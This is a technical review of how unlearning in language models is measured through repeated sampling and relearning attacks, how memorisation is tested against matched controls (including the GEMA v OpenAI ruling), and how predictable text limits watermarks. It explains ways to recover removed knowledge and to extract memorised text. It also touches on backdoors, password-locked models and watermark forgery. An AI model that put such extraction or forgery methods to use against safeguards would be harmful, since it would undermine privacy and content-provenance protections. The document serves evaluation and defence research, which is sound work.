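The table gives results for a small Llama 3.2 model on TOFU at temperature 1. A separate classifier judged whether each answer implied the correct answer. The last column is the average score on questions about the authors the model should still know.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Score on retained authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
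| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 24.6% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% | 37.7% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

The leak rate varies between questions, so the curves rise more slowly than the formula predicts for a single p. This variation also means that one sample per question can rank the methods wrongly. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO when each question is sampled once, but more often when each is sampled 128 times.

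Averages also hide the problem. Under greedy decoding, the NPO model leaked on 19% of the questions. When answers were sampled instead, the questions that had looked safe leaked in 10.7% of answers, while those that had always leaked did so in only 62.4%. These changes nearly cancel, so the overall leak rate rose only to 20.5%.

NPO (negative preference optimisation) leaves an answer with some probability partly because its downward push weakens as the answer becomes rarer. It penalises an answer by (2/β) log(1 + rᵝ), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original one, so the push on the log-probability is proportional to rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). With β = 0.5, the value Reisizadeh and colleagues used, the push falls to 18% of its initial strength once the probability is a hundredth of what it was. This weakening protects the rest of the model. Simple gradient ascent, which is ordinary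 training run in reverse, does not weaken in this way and can ruin the model.

The MUSE-News score is the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's answer. For the NPO model, it rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128, close to the original model's 0.97.

The WMDP results are harder to interpret. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity, and found that the RMU model's chance of picking the correct option at least once rose with k, the number of samples. This rise alone doesn't show that knowledge remains, because random guessing among four options would also be right at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. Free-form answers, judged by a second model, are better evidence, and there too the RMU model leaked more as k grew. The NPO model stayed at 26% however many samples they drew, but it was producing gibberish, so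 the flat score isn't good evidence of perfect forgetting. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it 94% of the time.

All these figures depend on the sampling settings. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. On TOFU, leakage grew with k when p was 1, even at temperature 0.2, but hardly grew when p was 0.2, even at temperature 1. Setting p to 0.2 keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so it is close to greedy decoding.

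### One token can release the rest

One would expect long secrets to be safer than short ones, because every extra token multiplies the number of possible strings. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that this protection can largely disappear after the first sensitive token. They asked an unlearned model what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland, where the removed answer was £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" a probability of about 18%. Once it had written the 4, it gave the later tokens probabilities of 64% to 86%. (These are averages over only two leaking answers among 500.)

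A ten-token secret has a generation probability of 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or 0.39%, if its first token has a probability of 1% and each later token has a probability of 90% given the ones before it. The chance that it appears at least once in 128 samples is 39%. If every token had a probability of 1%, the secret's probability would be only 10⁻²⁰. The first token accounts for 6.6 of the secret's 8 bits of surprise, but a greedy test can't show whether that token's probability is 1% or one in a billion.

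Shen and colleagues found backdoors using a similar effect, in which each token of a planted output makes the next one much more likely.

### The bus to Hel

One question in *Leak@k* asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669, which only the original model gave under greedy decoding. When the researchers drew 64 samples at temperature 0.2, all three unlearned models in the example produced "669", which seems to show that none of them had forgotten it.

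But a model retrained without the removed articles also produced "669". It may have guessed, since a bus company that drops the number 666 will probably pick one close to it. If 669 is one of twenty equally plausible replacements, 64 samples will include it 96% of the time. The fact may also have appeared elsewhere in the retrained model's training data. Either way, the answer alone can't show that an unlearned model still retains information from the article.

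One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. Over 128 samples at the same temperature, the NPO model produced the removed name, Moshe Ben-David, while the closest the retrained model came was "Amos Golan". This is much better evidence that a memory survived, because the name is hard to guess and the retrained model never produced it.

The results in the TOFU table should be compared with the baseline, a retrained model that never saw the 20 authors yet "leaks" 62% of the answers over 128 samples. Some questions, such as which genre an author writes in, have few plausible answers, so the model can guess the right one. The classifier's mistakes also add up. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 200, it would find at least one leak in 128 harmless answers 47% of the time.

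The original model leaks 26 points more than this baseline and the NPO model 12 points more, so NPO removed about half of the excess. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak slightly less than the retrained model. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that current methods give only an "illusion" of forgetting, but that description fits GradDiff much better than BLUR-NPO or LoUK. An average can still hide failures, because a model might leak some removed facts more often than the retrained model and others less often. Comparing the two models question by question would show this. The same kind of comparison is needed before calling a reproduced text memorised.

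*TULIP* (2026) also found that a model that had never trained on the removed material still predicted 61% of the target tokens, presumably because much of any answer is grammar or repeats the question.

### Should a retrained model be the standard?

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the material. In one common definition, the probability of any outcome under unlearning is at most e^ε times its probability under retraining, plus a small allowance δ, and the same bound holds with the two swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the two probabilities may differ by about 10%. An unlearned model can therefore violate the condition by giving an answer too rarely as well as too often. A model that refuses every question about a topic may never leak the material, but it does not behave like a model that never saw it.

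Yoon and colleagues accept that nobody will retrain a frontier model for every deletion request. They suggest using a substitute and stating what it is, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the material. Even a properly retrained model is an imperfect reference. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the remaining data may contain related information and that a different training recipe would give a different reference.

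The right standard also depends on why the developer wants the information gone. If a newspaper demands the removal of its articles, it is acceptable for the model to still guess "669". But if the aim is to keep people from getting dangerous instructions, a correct guess does as much harm as a remembered answer, so the developer needs a low leak rate regardless of what a retrained model would output.

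### More certain or less certain?

Scholten and colleagues proposed making the model more certain. Their method extends NPO with a penalty for high entropy on the questions to forget, so that the model gives nearly the same harmless answer each time. A smaller term with the opposite sign helps keep its answers to other questions varied. The method also sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's top tokens have an average probability above 0.9. On TOFU, a strong penalty brought the variation in leakage close to zero. General performance changed little in most tests, although in one it fell from 0.503 to 0.469.

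Reisizadeh and colleagues object that the penalty makes outputs less varied and doesn't stop the leaks. In their test, NPO leaked 76.4% with the penalty and 74.5% without it. But they didn't fully test the original method, because they used another model and a learning rate ten times lower, and the version they describe has neither the protective term nor the temperature switch.

In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) aim to make the model less certain, because pushing down one answer may only move its probability to a synonym. Their method, PALU, levels out the scores of the 5,000 most likely tokens at the first three positions of each sensitive phrase. Treating more positions brought almost no further gain, as expected if the first few tokens control the rest. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise takes high entropy as a sign of real forgetting,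 since a model that never learned a fact should be unsure of it.

An unsure model sometimes guesses right. If it spreads its probability evenly over twenty plausible answers, including the true one, 128 samples will contain the true answer 99.9% of the time. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never reveals the true one, but a model that had never seen the material wouldn't be so sure of itself. Developers therefore can't fully prevent the model from revealing the answer while also making it behave as if it had never seen the material.

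PALU also makes forgotten texts too unlikely. Zhai and colleagues measured how often a forgotten text gets a higher likelihood than a comparable text the model never saw, so 0.5 would mean the two kinds look the same. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the model retrained without the forgotten texts scored 0.36, and PALU scored 0.14. Because texts this unlikely stand out, an observer could work out what the developer removed.

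Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method called RULE. After a first round of unlearning, it samples 20 answers to each question in the forget set, picks out the ones that leak and adds them to the material to forget. It then trains again, and repeats the cycle three times. On TOFU this takes about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the first round alone. Leakage over 128 samples fell to 4.1%, and the score on retained authors was the highest in the table.

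The TOFU result probably overstates how well RULE works, because the training used the same questions as the test, and the same kind of classifier picked out the leaks in both. On MUSE-News, where the researchers wrote separate training questions, RULE did much less well. Its leakage score at 128 samples was 0.68, better than the other methods but far from zero, and its score on material to keep fell to 0.20 from the original model's 0.32. A leak rate of 4% on TOFU, compared with 62% for the retrained model, shows strong suppression, but not that the model has become like one never trained on material about the authors.

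Unlearning tests now normally include repeated sampling. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes it among its standard ways to recover removed knowledge.

### Does the knowledge return after more training?

A model may still contain information that never leaks in its sampled answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders to read text out of models' internal states. The decoders recovered a significant amount of removed text word for word from models whose outputs contained almost none of it.

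Further training can bring such information back, much as a few demonstrations restored the abilities of password-locked models. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. On computer security questions, the original model scored 57.6%. Unlearning with RMU cut this to 28.7%, close to chance, and retraining brought it back to 54.6%. The retraining data did not include the tested facts, so the model must have kept most of them in some form.

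Xiao and colleagues trace this to the directions in which a model's internal activity varies most. Common unlearning methods mainly change those few directions, and further training quickly changes them back. When the researchers combined a different unlearning method with two techniques that move the changes to other directions, retraining raised the score only from 25.9% to 31.6%, and the model lost almost no general knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the size of the change to the weights poorly predicts whether unlearning will last. It matters more whether the change affects the weights that the removed knowledge depends on and spares the others.

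*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that new training data can bring removed answers back even when it covers different material, if its questions have a similar structure. In an experiment with invented authors, training on such questions about other authors restored names that the model had stopped giving.

Any model can learn a fact from training data that contains it, so relearning tests also need a retrained model for comparison. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison on TOFU. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training quickly recovered the removed answers, while the retrained model resisted relearning better than any unlearned model.

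A model might also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, show that this happens with some defences. One such defence simulates later fine-tuning during training and penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, which also penalises useful learning. Li and colleagues instead compare the defended model with an undefended copy that has received the same update. This lowered relearning by about 30 points when the new data included removed facts and by about 10 points when it didn't, and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points.

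These defences are recent, and results for older methods are poor. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no method withstood fine-tuning, and nearly all of the performance on hazardous biology questions returned within 200 training steps. A company that keeps control of its model can apply the unlearning again after each round of fine-tuning, but if it publishes the weights, it can't do this for copies that other people fine-tune.

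## When does reproducing a text show that a model memorised it?

A model that never saw the article about the bus to Hel might still guess the new route number, but we wouldn't expect it to guess a whole paragraph. If a model picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000, it would produce a particular 50-token passage with a probability of about 10⁻²⁵⁵. So it seems that a model must have copied the passage from its training data if it writes it out.

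Trained models don't pick tokens uniformly, though, and some long passages are easy to predict. For example, a model can continue a list of numbers correctly for pages. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an informal test in which Llama 3.1 70B was given a nonsense phrase repeated several times and kept repeating it with high probability. Showing that a model memorised a passage therefore requires showing that the model gives it a higher probability than similar text it never saw.

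### How many samples does it take?

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a training text and checking whether greedy decoding produces exactly the next 50. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how this test can miss text that users could obtain. In one example, Pythia 12B matched the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The model ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the output diverged. With the correct 37th token in place, greedy decoding would have produced the rest of the continuation. When the model instead sampled from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation.

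Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many samples someone would need. If q is the generation probability of the continuation, they call a text (n, p)-extractable when n independent samples produce it at least once with probability p or more. Solving the usual formula for repeated samples for n gives the number needed:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

With q at 16.2%, four samples give a slightly better than even chance of reproducing the text at least once, and 17 give a 95% chance. One pass of the model over the known text is enough to compute q, so there is no need to draw samples. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 texts by drawing 1,000 samples for each, and the results matched.

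They then applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the emails with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 3.07% with the 12-billion-parameter one. With unlimited samples, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. However, the greedy test can overstate the risk from someone who makes only a few attempts. If an email counts only when it has a 99.9% chance of appearing, the smaller model needs more than 169 samples per email to reach its greedy rate.

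Diffusion language models need a slightly different calculation because they fill in blanked-out tokens in an order that can vary between runs. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) average q over several runs in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*.

With enough samples, a model might produce text it never saw. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam-filtering collection that was not in the training data. They counted an email if 500,000 samples would have a 90% chance of producing it at least once. Pythia 2.8B met this threshold for 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. This is good evidence that most of the Enron matches came from memory. But the two collections differ in other ways, and the result doesn't show how high q must be before a particular email counts as memorised.

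### Comparing with text the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues put Wikipedia passages in a prompt and asked a chat version of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, to repeat them. It exactly repeated 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of the passages from articles that appeared after its training. Without the second group for comparison, a researcher could mistake copying from the prompt for memorisation.

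A test that Avi Schwarzschild and others proposed in 2024 has a less obvious version of this problem. It counts a sentence as memorised if a computer search finds a prompt, shorter than the sentence, that makes the model write it. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to pass with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training. (They had loosened the success criterion for both sentences, and the prompt for Brunson's contained some of his words.)

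In a *matched comparison*, researchers collect control texts that the model can't have seen but that match the candidate text in source, format and length. They score the controls and the candidate in the same way, for example by generation probability after a 50-token prompt. The controls show how well the model predicts such text without having memorised it.

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test with the *conformal p-value*. With N controls, it is

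(1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

With 19 controls, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%, if they all score lower than the candidate, and 3/20, or 15%, if two of them score the same or higher. An unseen candidate chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. The test does not assume any particular distribution of scores.

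The number of controls limits how strong a claim can be. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a candidate had to beat the fifth-highest control (5/5,001 is just under 0.1%). The lowest rate that many controls can support is one in 5,001. The counting argument's far smaller figure, one in 10²⁵⁵, applies only to a program that types at random.

The 0.1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of controls the researchers might have drawn. For 95% of those sets, the true rate lies between about 0.03% and 0.2%. The 0.1% also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages should expect about five false alarms. If a candidate fails the test, the model may still have memorised it, but this prompt doesn't elicit it.

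### Ten tokens and fifty tokens

Cooper and colleagues ran their main experiment on the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and the end of the training data in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage to continue for another 10 or 50 tokens.

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
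| --- | --- | --- |
| Training passages that greedy decoding reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Unseen passages that greedy decoding reproduced | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Generation probability a passage must exceed, for 0.1% false positives | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that level, minus expected false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

(The rates for unseen passages include one extra match, as the p-value formula does.)

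If a model chose tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would match a given 10-token passage with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. The real model reproduced unseen 10-token passages about 24% as often as training ones, so ordinary prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When it had to predict only one token, it was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the unseen ones.

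At 50 tokens, greedy decoding matched 37 training passages and one control, and that control turned out to contain text from before 2024. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation in this setting.

The last two rows of the table use generation probabilities instead of greedy decoding. Many unseen 10-token passages are easy to predict, so a training passage stands out only if its probability is above 95%. Unseen 50-token passages almost never have a high probability, so a training passage stands out even with a probability of about one in 100,000. The longer passages therefore reveal more memorisation, even though the model reproduces them much less often.

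Cooper and colleagues criticise several published measures for relying on short matches without controls. One of these, book memorisation coverage, counts every run of five or more matching words. The usual minimum in this field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

### Finding good controls

If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons other than memorisation, the threshold will be too low, and the test will label predictable text as memorised. For example, a researcher who compared well-known quotations with random strings would find a difference even if the model had memorised none of the quotations.

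Controls that the model has in fact seen cause the opposite error. A text's publication date isn't enough to show that the model never saw it, because a Wikipedia article from 2024 can contain a paragraph from 2019. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 controls, and ten of those 12 had some of the highest scores. When they removed the 12, the measured memorisation rate at the strictest level rose from 0.44% to 3.06%.

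Sometimes there is no closely matched unseen text to compare against. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a researcher testing for memorisation of his Sherlock Holmes stories would have to use other unseen detective stories and make a weaker claim. A developer can avoid this difficulty by planting a random string in the training data, because a model would be unlikely to write that string unless it had been trained on it.

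### Whole books

For a single book, Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They took four books from Books3, a collection in Llama 3.1's training data, and paired each with a book that the same author published after the model's training. They moved a window through both books, calculating the probability of each 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it. They used the highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for the older one.

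They first had to strip the newer books of quotations. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly memorised.

| Book in the training data | Threshold for Llama 3.1 70B | Share of the book above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
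| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

Once quotations were excluded, the highest probability the model assigned to any 50-token passage of Dan Brown's new novel was roughly 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.38 per token. This is 234 orders of magnitude above the uniform figure of 10⁻²⁵⁵. Anyone who used the uniform figure as the baseline would therefore conclude that the model had memorised passages of a novel that didn't exist when it was trained.

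These results have no guaranteed false-positive rate, because each threshold comes from a single book and neighbouring windows share most of their text. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the apparent memorisation remains when the threshold is 100,000 times higher (last column). The shares may still include famous lines that the older books quote from elsewhere, because Cooper and colleagues removed quotations only from the controls.

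*Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but only one of its passages exceeded the threshold. A low score therefore doesn't show that a developer didn't train on a book.

### Memorised but out of reach

A passage with a probability just above 10⁻²¹ counts as memorised in this comparison, but a user will almost certainly never see it by chance. A 95% chance of generating it at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ samples. At a thousand samples per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

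Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a text must meet two conditions to count as "extractably memorised". Its score must exceed the threshold from the matched comparison, and the model must be nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text meets the first condition, and 12.3% meets both when the limit is 100,000 attempts per passage. If up to five tokens may differ, the extractable share is at least 18.7%.

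The limit also depends on the extraction method. A systematic search through likely continuations takes about as much compute as 20 samples, yet it found another 1.8% of the book, word for word, that 100,000 random samples would probably miss. It may therefore be possible to extract a text even when random sampling is unlikely to produce it.

### Completing text that researchers removed

The main challenge to using reproduction as evidence of memorisation is that models can write text missing from their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Given the first 25 tokens of a document, their 1.6-billion-parameter model wrote the next 25 exactly for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token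 openings from the data and trained a new model, which still completed about 40% of the openings.

Near-copies in the training data explain most of these completions. Liu and colleagues searched the data for a random selection of the surviving texts and found near-copies of every one, which differed just enough to escape the filter. When the researchers also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1% of the texts survived, and more of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively reinventing a text.

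*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal experiment with a small OLMo 2 model. Many of the texts the original model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this gap. They fine-tuned models on copies of recent texts in which they had replaced some tokens with random ones or randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to write one of the texts exactly, although it had never seen an intact copy.

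Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy should count as training data, so a model that completes such a text has still memorised it. They also object to the conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. Liu and colleagues don't quite draw that conclusion. They report a high overlap between the texts a model completes and the texts in its training data, and attribute the exceptions mainly to definitions based only on matching runs of tokens. The two groups largely agree about what happened but disagree about what "in the training data" should mean.

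A developer can't refute a claim of memorisation by showing that an exact search of the training data finds nothing. Someone who extracts a page of a novel from a model has good evidence that the page was in the training data, but not that the developer used a particular copy of the book, since the page could have come from a fan site or a review.

We can estimate how often a model would match a training text by luck from how often it produces comparable texts that it hasn't seen. This gives a much better estimate than treating the model as if it typed at random, which is the mistake in the counting argument. Some people make the same mistake when they defend developers by saying that a model's output is random, so a match could be luck, like a monkey at a typewriter eventually typing Shakespeare.

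### Coincidence in the Munich court

The Regional Court of Munich I considered this question when GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025 the court largely ruled in GEMA's favour. OpenAI had argued that its models learn general patterns and don't store specific training data. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright with its latest ruling*, which cites the court's press release, the judges compared the original lyrics with the models' output and found that the length and complexity of the songs ruled out coincidence.

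Length alone would be a weak reason, because a chorus that repeats one line eight times is long but easy to continue. Complexity is a better reason if it means that the words are hard to predict. The court also had two facts that are not part of the counting argument. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that both sides agreed OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to an editorial headnote to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the comparison was between the original work and the output of a simple prompt, so the models weren't just repeating lyrics that someone had pasted in.

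One could test the court's conclusion directly by asking the same models, in the same way but with web search off, for the lyrics of similar songs released after their training. If the models almost never got those right, coincidence would be a very poor explanation for the nine songs. The results for 50-token passages suggest the models would almost never succeed, although those results come from Wikipedia text and a different model.

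According to another headnote, memorisation counts as copying under German law because the model holds the work in a fixed form and people can make it perceptible indirectly. Simple prompts produced the nine lyrics, so the second condition was easy to meet. It would be harder to apply to a memorised passage that a model would need 10²¹ samples to produce. LG München I (2025) lists an appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

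## How does predictable text limit a watermark?

A developer can use a *watermark* to tell whether its model wrote a text, such as an essay or email. A watermark is a statistical signal that the developer places in generated text with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can detect it later. The EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Google uses a method called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, Anthropic is adding a version of it to Claude, and OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October 2026.

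Whether a detector recognises marked text depends on how much choice the model had when generating it. How often the detector flags unmarked text depends on the threshold and on what ordinary text is like. The key is normally a random number too long to guess, but its size doesn't determine either of these. Forgery is a separate problem, and it may not require finding the key. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) cites published work that inferred watermark patterns from models' outputs without doing so.

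### How a key marks a text

SynthID-Text and several other designs go back to a method that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends this method. At each step, a program computes a number R between 0 and 1 for every candidate for the next token, using the key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself. The same inputs always give the same number, but the numbers look uniformly random to anyone without the key. The program then picks the candidate with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gives that candidate.

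Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" (Anthropic's example). It gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.8. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or 0.31, and "grey" scores 0.8^(1/0.4), or 0.57, so the program writes "grey", which has the higher score. After different words the key would assign different numbers, and "overcast" might be chosen. If the model had given "overcast" a probability of 0.99, the program would have chosen it with almost any numbers.

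Averaged over all possible keys, each token still comes up with exactly the probability p that the model assigns it. This is because −(ln R)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. The token with the largest R^(1/p) has the shortest waiting time, and because the rates add up to one, each token has the shortest waiting time with probability p.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model. It recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). If the text is unrelated to the key, each term has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An unmarked text of 400 tokens therefore scores about 400, with a standard deviation of √400, or 20. Marked text scores higher because its tokens tend to have high values of R.

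Other watermarks influence the choice of token differently. A method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses the key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", then raises the probability of the green tokens, which the detector counts. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text has about a 0.2% chance of containing 65 or more green tokens in 100. SynthID-Text draws many candidate tokens and runs a tournament between them, using the key to decide each match.

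Aaronson's method replaces all the randomness in sampling with the key, so the same prompt and key always produce the same text. Sander and colleagues restore some variety by switching at random between two keys. If the second key picks 10% of the tokens, marked text scores about 10% fewer standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If each key picks half the tokens, the detector needs twice as many tokens for the same confidence.

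OpenAI's textGrain explicitly limits how much randomness the key may use up. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, gives a simplified example in which a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the probability of each word is still 50%. With any one key, the entropy of the choice falls from 0.69 to 0.61 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), so the watermark uses about 12% of the entropy and leaves the rest for variety.

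### The signal depends on entropy

When a model gives the next token a probability of 1, the program picks that token whatever its number is. The number is then as random as in unmarked text, so the token adds no evidence of a watermark. Under Aaronson's method, a chosen token of probability 1/k has a mean score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The mean score is 2.93 for a token with probability 1/10, 1.5 for probability 1/2, and 1 for probability 1, which is the same as in unmarked text.

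From this, Sander and colleagues derive a lower bound on the expected score of a marked text with T tokens and total entropy H:

expected score ≥ T + (π²/6 − 1) H ≈ T + 0.645 H

They define H as the sum of −p ln p over only the tokens that the model chose. Each term is at most 1/e, or about 0.37 nats, so H can never reach 1 nat per token. But the exact mean scores give the same bound with ordinary Shannon entropy in place of H. A chosen token's mean score exceeds 1 by at least 0.645 times its surprise, ln(1/p), and the average surprise over the model's possible choices is the Shannon entropy.

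The table applies the bound to 400 tokens.

| Shannon entropy per token | Branching factor | Minimum expected excess score | In standard deviations of unmarked text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 nat | 2.7 | 258 | 12.9 |
| 0.2 nats | 1.2 | 52 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 nats | 1.05 | 13 | 0.6 |

To keep false alarms to 1%, a detector has to set its threshold about 2.4 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Whatever the length of the key, it would almost never miss a marked text with 1 nat of entropy per token, but if the bound were exact, it would catch only a little over half of marked texts at 0.2 nats and a few per cent at 0.05 nats.

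The true excess can be higher than the bound. If every step is a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.2 nats per token, but the expected excess over 400 tokens is about 65, or 3.2 standard deviations. Longer texts make the watermark easier to detect, but the improvement is slow because the excess grows in proportion to the length while the noise grows with its square root. A text with 0.05 nats per token must be 16 times as long as one with 0.2 nats to stand out equally well, or 6,400 tokens instead of 400.

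These low values are realistic, since tuning can reduce the branching factor to about 1.2 at the start of an output. Lowering the temperature weakens the watermark signal further, and greedy decoding leaves no choice of token for the key to influence.

### Counting only the tokens that matter

Real text mixes predictable and unpredictable tokens, and a simple sum over all of them makes the watermark harder to detect than it needs to be. Suppose 80 of the 400 tokens have 1 nat of entropy each and the other 320 are certain. The average is 0.2 nats, and the total score has an excess of 52, or 2.6 standard deviations. But the 320 certain tokens contribute only noise. If the detector could leave them out, the standard deviation would fall to √80, or about 9, and the same excess would be 5.8 standard deviations.

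Sander and colleagues approximate this by giving more weight to tokens where a second model's predictions have high entropy. These entropy estimates are imperfect because the second model is given the text without the original prompt. In their tests, the typical p-value for marked text was about 1 in 60,000 without weighting. It fell to 1 in 1.6 million when a very small model supplied the weights, and to 1 in 160 million with the full model that generated the text.

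An earlier study, *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025), found only modest gains from a related idea, dropping every token below an entropy threshold. That study had models rewrite existing texts, and its detector didn't have access to the originals. The paraphrasing model may have given a probability near 1 to a word that seems hard to predict without the original.

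### What any watermark needs

Predictable text limits any watermark that, like Aaronson's, produces only texts the model might have written anyway. Suppose a prompt has N equally likely answers, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of α, meaning that it flags any given unmarked text with probability α over the random choice of key. The chance that it flags at least one of the N answers is at most Nα, so the chance that it detects the watermarked answer is also at most Nα. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million and 12 possible answers, the detector will recognise the watermarked answer at most 12 times in a million. Reliable detection at that rate takes about a million equally likely answers, or 20 bits of entropy.

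If the answers aren't equally likely, a single common one can defeat the watermark. When a model gives one answer 90% of the time, the detector can either flag that answer, and wrongly flag everyone else who writes it, or miss at least 90% of the model's output.

In 2024 Christ, Gunn and Zamir published a watermark that no efficient test without the key can distinguish from the model's ordinary output, even after many queries. Aaronson's method doesn't meet this standard, because anyone who repeats a prompt can see that the answer never changes. An undetectable watermark can't make rare answers noticeably more common, because that would make it detectable. It therefore has to use the entropy the model already has, so the argument above applies to it. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, say more generally that every scheme that marks text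 during generation fails when the output is nearly fixed.

The entropy a watermark needs depends on how much editing it should survive. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, explain that the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir works even when the entropy per token is very low, provided a large block of text stays unchanged. Later undetectable schemes tolerate many changed tokens, but they need entropy per token that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and a bigger vocabulary doesn't by itself make real text less predictable.

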